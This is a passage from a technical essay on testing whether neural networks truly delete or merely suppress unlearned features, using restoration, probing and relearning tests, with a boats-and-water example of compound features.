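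Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used a related method on image classifiers. They used 12 methods to make a pretrained Vision Transformer forget birds. With a sparse autoencoder, they found latents for birds and moved them in the unlearned network towards their values in the original network, multiplying the difference by ten. Four methods had cut accuracy on birds to 0%, and this restored it to more than 95% at each of the three layers tested. One of the four was retraining the pretrained network without any pictures of birds, so the features for birds probably came from its earlier training on millions of other images.

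Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress a class. Their test shows that the later layers can still use bird features, but it doesn't show that the unlearned network still computes those features, because the inserted values come from the original network. They also report restored accuracy only for birds, and a network that labelled every picture "bird" would score 100% on pictures of birds.

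EU-K, which resets some layers, was the only method that stayed at 0% throughout, and the study counts it as deletion. *The Unseen Threat* reaches a different conclusion about EU-K in another type of network, where the layers that were not reset still held much information about the removed data. Resetting the layers that use a feature would prevent the restoration test from recovering it, even if earlier layers still computed it.

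Linear probes of class unlearning need the same care. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that one method left classifiers with 0% to 10% accuracy on the removed class, but linear probes recovered 36% to 78%. A fair test compares these results with the same probe on a network that never saw the class, since that network might also have features that help a probe identify it.

### Adapting the tests to separation

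None of these experiments tested whether a compound feature had been separated. Separation requires both parts to survive, so the network should identify both boats and water correctly in all four groups. Testing only boats isn't enough, because a network that has lost the water part entirely could still identify every boat correctly.

Each probe should now predict its own label but not the other. To check that later layers use the two parts independently, an experimenter can add the water direction to the activations for a boat on land. The output for water should rise and the output for boats should stay the same. Adding the boat direction to the activations for empty water should raise only the output for boats. If the probes pass but these interventions change both outputs, the layer separates the parts but the readout still links them.

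Restoring the old readout helps locate the change. If the output then stops distinguishing boats from water but the probes still can, the repair depends on the new readout, and later fine-tuning of that readout could undo it.

For compound features, the relearning test consists of training the network briefly on the old data and then testing it again on the four groups. The result must be compared with that of a reference network, here one trained only on the new data. For example, after training on the new data, the boat autoencoder with two hidden dimensions and weight decay reconstructs 90% of the difference between boats and water. When it is trained on the old data again, it loses half of that in 2.1 units of training time, even if it never had a compound feature before. The return of the compound feature therefore indicates incomplete separation only if it happens faster than in the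 reference network.
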